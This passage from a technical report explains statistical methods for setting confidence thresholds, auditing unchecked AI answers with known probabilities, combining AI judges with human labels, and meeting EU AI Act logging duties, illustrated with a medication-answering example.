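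SC-LEC first uses one set of labelled cases to certify a cautious starting threshold. It then measures the *margin*, which is coverage multiplied by the error limit minus the error rate. Finally, it uses fresh cases to loosen the threshold, but only as far as the margin would allow if every additional answer were wrong. For example, with a 20% limit, a starting threshold with 60% coverage and a 10% error rate has a margin of 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.06. With about 1,000 fresh cases, each additional wrong answer reduces the margin by (1 − 0.2)/1,000 = 0.0008, so the threshold can move past at most 0.06/0.0008 = 75 cases.

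On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's coverage from 67.3% to 77.5%. Of the additional answers, 23.4% were wrong, but the overall error rate was 7.8%, well below the 20% limit. The method was very cautious, since LEC answered almost every question and stayed within the limit with an error rate of 16.0%. Learn then Test kept more answers than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons, and it offers a high-probability guarantee for the threshold actually chosen. Given these results, an operator has little reason to prefer SC-LEC.

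### When a small group has most of the errors

A system can meet an overall error limit and still have a dangerously high error rate on one group of questions. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers about medicines, 9,500 on old drugs and 500 on new ones, and 50 answers in each group are wrong. The overall error rate is 1%, but the rate is about 0.5% for old drugs and 10% for new ones.

Certifying each group separately takes many cases. With ten groups and a Bonferroni correction, each group needs 528 accepted cases without an error, or 5,280 in total. HG-CRC reduces this problem by arranging groups in a tree, with all cases at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty at the bottom. A case is first tested against the threshold for its most specific group. If it fails, or if the group had too few cases to certify a threshold, it moves up to the next level. The method sets each higher threshold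 using only the cases not accepted at lower levels, because those are harder than average.

Salem and colleagues tested HG-CRC on ARC-Challenge with a 10% limit and a δ of 5%, repeating the test on 500 random splits. All the questions were about science, so the groups were based only on difficulty (easy, medium or hard), estimated from the model's confidence.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Error rate | Splits over the limit |
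|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | HG-CRC | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HG-CRC | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | One threshold | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HG-CRC | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The single threshold exceeded the limit about twice as often as δ allows (5%). Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled cases, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any number. The more likely cause is that they chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for that choice. Chance variation in the test halves would add to the effect. HG-CRC corrects for the number of groups but not for the 100 thresholds within each group, so its proof has the same gap.

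Most of HG-CRC's extra safety came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until its coverage matched HG-CRC's, the worst group exceeded the limit in 1.0% of splits with either method for Qwen, and in 2.0% and 2.2% for Llama. However, HG-CRC finds a safe level of coverage automatically, whereas the single threshold was set to match the level HG-CRC had found.

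The guarantee also doesn't cover the error rate across all the hard questions that the system answers. If the threshold for hard questions rejects a case and the top-level threshold accepts it, an error counts against the top level, so the overall error rate on hard questions could exceed the limit. The version in the experiments also reuses labelled cases between levels, which adds a chance of failure that was below 1% on average but as high as 34% in the worst case. Giving each level its own labelled cases avoids this extra risk but reduces coverage by up to 5.5 points.

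### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. They no longer hold under *distribution shift*, a change in the cases or conditions after calibration. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold for Qwen on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix that was half hard and 17% easy. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of splits. It still exceeded the limit in 31% of splits when a different model's confidence determined which questions were hard, so the failure did not depend on how they defined difficulty.

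Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced these failures to between 0% and 2%. They work because the error rate within each group stays about the same when the mix of groups changes. They don't protect against questions within a group becoming harder or the model's behavior changing.

Changing the prompt alone can make a threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step, the error rate among answers that passed the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt brought the rate down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A more formal wording of the original prompt hardly changed the error rate. Operators can't easily tell in advance which changes matter, so it is safer to recalibrate after every change to the model or prompt.

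When the changes are gradual or unannounced, the operator can keep adjusting the threshold as verdicts arrive, as Selective Strong Verification does. A simpler rule for confidence scores between 0 and 1, based on a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, is

new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α)

where η is a step size and e is 1 if the system has just given a wrong answer and 0 otherwise.

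This rule restores a guarantee without any assumption about the cases. Once the threshold passes 1, the system abstains on everything, makes no errors and lets the threshold fall again, so the threshold can never exceed 1 + η. Adding up all the changes over T cases then shows that wrong answers make up at most

α + (1 + η)/(ηT)

of the total. With a step size of 0.01 and a 1% limit, the bound is about 2% after 10,000 cases and 1.1% after 100,000.

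The guarantee covers only the long-run average over all cases, including those where the system abstains. Months of excessive caution can offset a bad week after a software update, so the guarantee doesn't protect the patients who ask that week. It doesn't protect each group either, unless the operator runs a separate rule for each one. The rule also needs a quick verdict on every answer. If the only evidence of a mistake is a bleed three weeks later, the threshold will rise too late. Selective Strong Verification needs fewer verdicts because it checks only a random sample of the answers it accepts.

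## Auditing a policy in use

Operators can correct a threshold only if they find out about errors, and in most systems they find out only when someone has checked. If a pharmacist reviews every draft with a confidence below 80%, the operator soon has a good idea of how often those drafts are wrong. But patients act on the drafts above 80% without review, so the operator learns about errors in those only from the occasional complaint.

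Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this obstacle in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when officers had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, but there were no such records when officers had refused a loan that the system would have approved.

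The records of a checking policy are lopsided in the same way. If the review threshold is 80%, an operator can use the records to evaluate a threshold of 70%, because the pharmacist has already reviewed every draft in between. The operator can't use them to evaluate a threshold of 90%, because the drafts between 80% and 90% weren't reviewed. Past reviews can therefore show that some reviews were unnecessary but never that more were needed, so an operator who relies on them will tend to review less and less.

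Without further assumptions, an analyst can give only a range. If the lender's AI system would have approved 150 applicants whom officers refused, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for cases where the person choosing what to check has seen something missing from the records, as when a reviewer picks out drafts that look odd. An exact estimate requires that the chance of a check depend only on recorded facts and that every kind of case have some chance of being checked.

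### Random audits with known probabilities

An operator can meet both conditions by having experts establish the truth for a random sample of the unchecked answers, much as Selective Strong Verification does with its random strong checks. The probability of an audit, q, can differ between answers but can never be zero, and the operator has to fix and record it before anyone sees the verdict. Each audited answer then counts as 1/q answers.

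Suppose a system has given 100,000 answers without a check:

| Confidence | Answers | Audited | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90,000 | 450 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Low | 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,450 | 41 | | 600 |

The estimated error rate is 600 in 100,000, or 0.6%. Dividing the 41 errors by the 1,450 audits gives 2.8%, nearly five times as high, because the operator audited doubtful answers more often. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that the weighted estimate is valid even if the confidence signal is badly calibrated. The signal only sorts answers into groups, and the answers to audit are drawn at random within each group.

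A third of the estimate comes from the single high-confidence error. If the audit had missed it, the estimate would have been 0.4%, and a second such error would have raised it to 0.8%. The variance of the estimate is

Σ W² × (1 − n/N) × e(1 − e)/n

summed over the groups, where W is the group's share of all answers, N its size, n the number audited and e its error rate. The high-confidence group contributes 92% of the variance. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.2% to 1.0%.

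That interval is unreliable when it depends on one error. Its lower end implies about 190 errors in total, but the low-confidence group alone almost certainly has more than 280. Combining exact intervals for the two groups gives a more believable range of about 0.4% to 1.5%, so this audit can't show that the system meets a 1% limit.

An audit that misses rare errors by chance would look more precise than one that finds them. If the true error rate among high-confidence answers is one in 450, an audit of 450 of them finds no errors 37% of the time. The formula then takes that group's error rate to be zero and gives an interval of 0.28% to 0.52% for the overall error rate, which excludes the true value of 0.6%.

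### Where to spend the audits

Auditing doubtful answers heavily is a good way to find errors but a poor way to measure the overall rate. If the estimated rates are correct, 1,450 audits would perform as follows:

| Design | High-confidence audits | Low-confidence audits | Errors found, on average | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 450 | 1,000 | 41 | ±0.41 points |
| One random sample | about 1,305 | about 145 | 9 | ±0.39 points |
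| Neyman allocation | 992 | 458 | 21 | ±0.32 points |

*Neyman allocation* minimises the variance by making the number of audits in each group proportional to W√(e(1 − e)). The operator would still audit doubtful answers more often than others, but about four times as often rather than 20 times.

Choi and colleagues simulated such audits on 8,000 exam questions with known answers. With 200 labels, their estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy, which was 80.5%, had a typical error of 4.6 percentage points when they audited the same number of answers in every confidence band. Auditing each band in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.5 points, and Neyman allocation reduced it to 2.4. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence helped a little with the last two methods but made the estimates much less accurate when the audits were divided equally.

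Neyman allocation depends on error rates the operator doesn't yet have. Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten audits per group to estimate them. Ten is too few when errors are rare, because a group with a 4% error rate would show no errors in ten audits about two-thirds of the time. The previous quarter's audit gives better estimates.

### What to measure

An overall error rate doesn't show which part of the policy is failing. These measures do, although several of them require audits of checked cases as well as unchecked ones:

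| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Missed checks: wrong answers that went out unchecked | Weighted random audit |
| Needless checks: checks that left the action unchanged | Compare the draft and planned action with the final ones |
| Harmful checks: right drafts that became wrong | Audit both the draft and the final answer |
| Error by group | Enough audits in each group, with its own interval |
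| Error by severity | Experts assign each error a cost, which the operator multiplies by 1/q |
| Reviewer accuracy | Mix in cases with known answers |
| Delay | Record typical and worst waits, including time in the queue |
| Full cost | Add audits, corrections and upkeep to the price of checks |

A policy isn't necessarily at fault if a large share of its checks find no error. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $250, as in the previous section, reviews can break even when only 2% of them find one.

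Small groups need a higher audit rate. At one audit per 200 answers, 2,000 questions about new drugs would get ten audits, and finding no errors in ten is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. After each batch of human labels, the method in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a model to predict which groups have the worst AI labels, and gives those groups more of the next batch. Weighting each audited answer by 1/q, where q is its probability of being audited, keeps the estimates unbiased.

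A single audited error can matter even more if it is severe. In the worked example, if each low-confidence error costs $50 and the one high-confidence error found in the audit cost $5,000, the estimated harm is $20,000 from low-confidence errors and $1 million from high-confidence errors. The operator should therefore raise the audit rate wherever a mistake could be very expensive, even if the model is confident.

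Auditors also make mistakes, and these can swamp a low error rate. Suppose that auditors recognise 90% of wrong answers and wrongly fault 0.5% of right ones. With a true error rate of 0.6%, they would report

0.9 × 0.6% + 0.005 × 99.4% = 1.04%

so nearly half of the reported errors would be false alarms. Choi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between the two accuracy figures, here 0.9 − 0.005. The correction works only if the operator has measured the false-alarm rate very precisely. When errors are rare, it is simpler to have a second expert examine every reported error, since there are only a few dozen. Known wrong answers, mixed in unannounced, then show how many real errors the auditors miss. Auditors should also reach a verdict before they see the model's confidence, to limit automation bias.

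### Records and recalibration

A good test of the records is whether someone else could replay a decision from them a year later and arrive at the same action. That takes:

- the question, any context the model received, and the versions of the model, prompt and settings
- the draft answer and its confidence signal
- the threshold, prices and error cost in force at the time
- each search query, with the version of the index and a copy of the passages returned
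- the action chosen, the chance of an audit and the result of the random draw
- who reviewed the case, what they saw, what they decided and how long it waited
- the final answer, and any outcome or complaint that followed

Operators often fail to record the audit probability, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Keeping a copy of the retrieved passages matters because a web page may change before anyone investigates. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI law, similarly recommends logging each use of the model and giving every dataset and training run its own identifier.

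Random audits are slow to detect deterioration. If the error rate among confident answers doubled in the worked example, the next audit would find two errors on average instead of one, and 41% of the time it would still find one or none. So an operator should recalibrate after a known change without waiting for the audit to react:

| Change | What goes out of date | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or settings | The link between confidence and accuracy | Label fresh answers and reset the threshold |
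| Search engine or index | Rescue and harm rates | Answer a sample with and without search |
| Prices or error costs | The threshold | Recompute it from the existing probabilities |
| Reviewers or their workload | Reviewer accuracy and delay | Test on known cases, then recompute the threshold |
| Kinds of question | The size of each group, and perhaps its error rate | Update the weights and audit the groups that grew |

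Some changes happen without notice, especially in a hosted search engine. Running the same few hundred questions every day can reveal these changes, but not show whether they made the answers worse.

An operator who tests each week's audit at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops confidence intervals that account for repeated testing. They are valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check the results after each audit and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

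### Combining AI labels with human ones

A language model can grade all 100,000 answers for much less than pharmacists would charge, but its verdicts may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human sample to measure the bias and subtract it:

estimate = AI's rate on all answers − (AI's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge marks 3.0% of all the answers as wrong. Pharmacists grade a random 1,000 of them and find nine errors. The judge marked 34 of that 1,000, including seven of the nine errors, so it overstated the sample's error rate by 3.4% − 0.9% = 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate gives an estimated error rate of 3.0% − 2.5% = 0.5% for all the answers. This is lower than the pharmacists' 0.9% because, by chance, the judge marked a larger share of the sample than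 of all the answers.

The method is unbiased however bad the judge is, but it can be less precise than using the human labels alone. In this example its margin of error is ±1.05 points, compared with ±0.59 for the pharmacists' labels alone. Its variance depends on how much the judge's verdicts differ from the human ones, and the judge disagreed with the pharmacists on 29 answers, although only nine of the system's answers were wrong. As a rough rule, this version helps only if the judge disagrees with people less often than the system makes mistakes. For a system with a 0.6% error rate, the judge would have to be about 99.4% accurate.

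*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. A weight of 0.2, close to the best for this judge, gives an estimate of 0.82% with a margin of ±0.54. The 100,000 AI verdicts then improve the estimate about as much as 180 extra human labels would.

Choi and colleagues also found that AI judges save few human labels. They used a different correction, based on the judge's separate error rates on right and wrong answers, and compared the number of human labels it needed with the number needed for a plain random audit. Only six of 56 pairings of a judge with another model saved labels on text questions, and none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate as a judge of GPT-5.5 but would have required four times as many human labels as a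 plain audit. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate as Sonnet. These figures apply only to that correction. An audit with a well-chosen λ gives a weak judge little weight, so it should rarely do much worse than an audit that uses human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference draws its human sample uniformly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead audit an answer more often when the AI is unsure of its label. Their estimate is the average, over all answers, of

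AI label + (human label − AI label)/q

where the second term counts only if a person audited the answer. If the AI label is always "no error", this reduces to the weighted audit in the worked example.

For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès make the audit rate q proportional to the AI's chance of being wrong, so a label with 60% confidence is 20 times as likely to be audited as one with 98%. Their variance formula implies that this ratio is too large. Each mistake in an AI label adds (1/q − 1) to the variance, which is 9 at an audit rate of 10% and 199 at a rate of 0.5%. The total is lowest when q is proportional to the square root of the chance of a mistake, which gives a ratio of about 4.5. Neyman allocation reduced the ratio in the worked example for the same reason.

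Zrnic and Candès report that their method can require over 80% fewer labels than classical methods, but they tested it on surveys, census records and proteins rather than rare errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores make the estimates noisy and the intervals wide. Giving every answer a minimum chance of being audited, however confident the AI is, limits both problems.

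### How much SCALE saves

Sometimes an operator needs only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to keep a system running. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, designed a procedure called SCALE to reach one cheaply. It decides between two possible error rates, for example 10% and 20%:

1. The operator collects a fixed pool of answers and starts a running score at zero.
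2. For each answer, SCALE asks either a person or an AI judge for a verdict, with probabilities that depend on the score so far.
3. After some AI verdicts, it also asks a person about the same answer.
4. Each verdict moves the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that verdict is under one rate than the other.
5. SCALE stops when the score crosses an upper or lower boundary. If the pool runs out first, it applies a conventional test that the operator chose beforehand.

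A human verdict of "wrong" is twice as likely at a 20% error rate as at 10%, so it adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-likelihood ratio. A judge that is right 80% of the time returns the same verdict 32% of the time at the higher rate and 26% at the lower one, so its verdict adds only 0.21.

Ham and colleagues set the cost of collecting an answer at 1, an AI verdict at 1 and a human verdict at 10. They compared SCALE with sequential tests that used only people or only the AI. Human-only testing was the cheaper of the two at every error target:

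| Accepted chance of a wrong decision | Human-only cost | SCALE cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,102 | 714 | 35% |
| 1% | 1,718 | 1,093 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 3,421 | 2,081 | 39% |

Every figure comes from a simulation with a million runs under each of the two error rates. No reviewer or language model took part, and the simulated judge had a known accuracy of 80%. The saving also depends on the price of a human verdict. At a 1% target, SCALE saved 36% when that price was 10 and about 20% when it was 5 or 20. It saved nothing at prices of 2 and 50, because using only people or only the AI was about as cheap.

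In practice, the operator first has to measure the judge's accuracy on answers that both the judge and a person have graded. Each such answer costs 12 at these prices. SCALE saved 625 in the test with a 1% target, so grading 53 answers this way would use up the whole saving, and at a 10% error rate only about five of them would be wrong. The method can still save money if the operator reuses the measurements for many tests, but a new AI judge or a new population of questions requires new measurements.

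The judge's accuracy would matter even more if errors were rare. In a test to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, one human verdict provides as much evidence as about 70 from the 80% accurate judge. Having people check only the answers that the judge marks as wrong would keep about 80% of the evidence for a little over a third of the cost. But the judge would miss a fifth of the errors, and the test would be misleading if it actually missed half of them.

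### What the law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The strictest apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, which are already subject to EU safety law.

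The Act's main requirements leave room for much weaker evidence than a statistical audit provides:

| Subject | What the Act requires | What an audit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Automatic records of events over the system's lifetime | The confidence, threshold and audit probability for each answer |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | A design that lets people oversee and override the system, and competent people to do so | Those people's measured accuracy on the cases they receive |
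| Accuracy (Article 15) | An appropriate level of accuracy, stated in the instructions | The error rate among unchecked answers in actual use, with an interval |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Systematic collection and analysis of performance data | A random sample with known probabilities |

Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and help deployers monitor the system in operation. For most systems, it doesn't list the data to record, so a provider could plausibly comply with logs that omit the audit probability. Without that probability, a weighted estimate is impossible. New search prices or tired reviewers can make a threshold wrong, but neither is likely to count as a substantial modification.

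Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, subject to other laws, including those on personal data. Six months is too short for some harms, such as the interval cancers that took the Swedish mammography researchers two years to count. An operator who expects delayed harm needs to keep at least the audited cases longer and have a legal basis for holding the patients' data.

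Under a separate clause of Article 19, banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. The clause doesn't require a lender to find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Article 88 of the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is closer to a statistical rule. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents, even ones that aren't serious, if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. They must also specify in advance how they will detect an increase. But an incident is counted only if somebody notices and reports it. A patient who bleeds after taking fluconazole with warfarin may never connect the bleeding to a chatbot's answer, and a simpler complaints form could raise the count without any rise in errors.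 A manufacturer that also audited a random sample of answers could distinguish a change in errors from a change in reporting.
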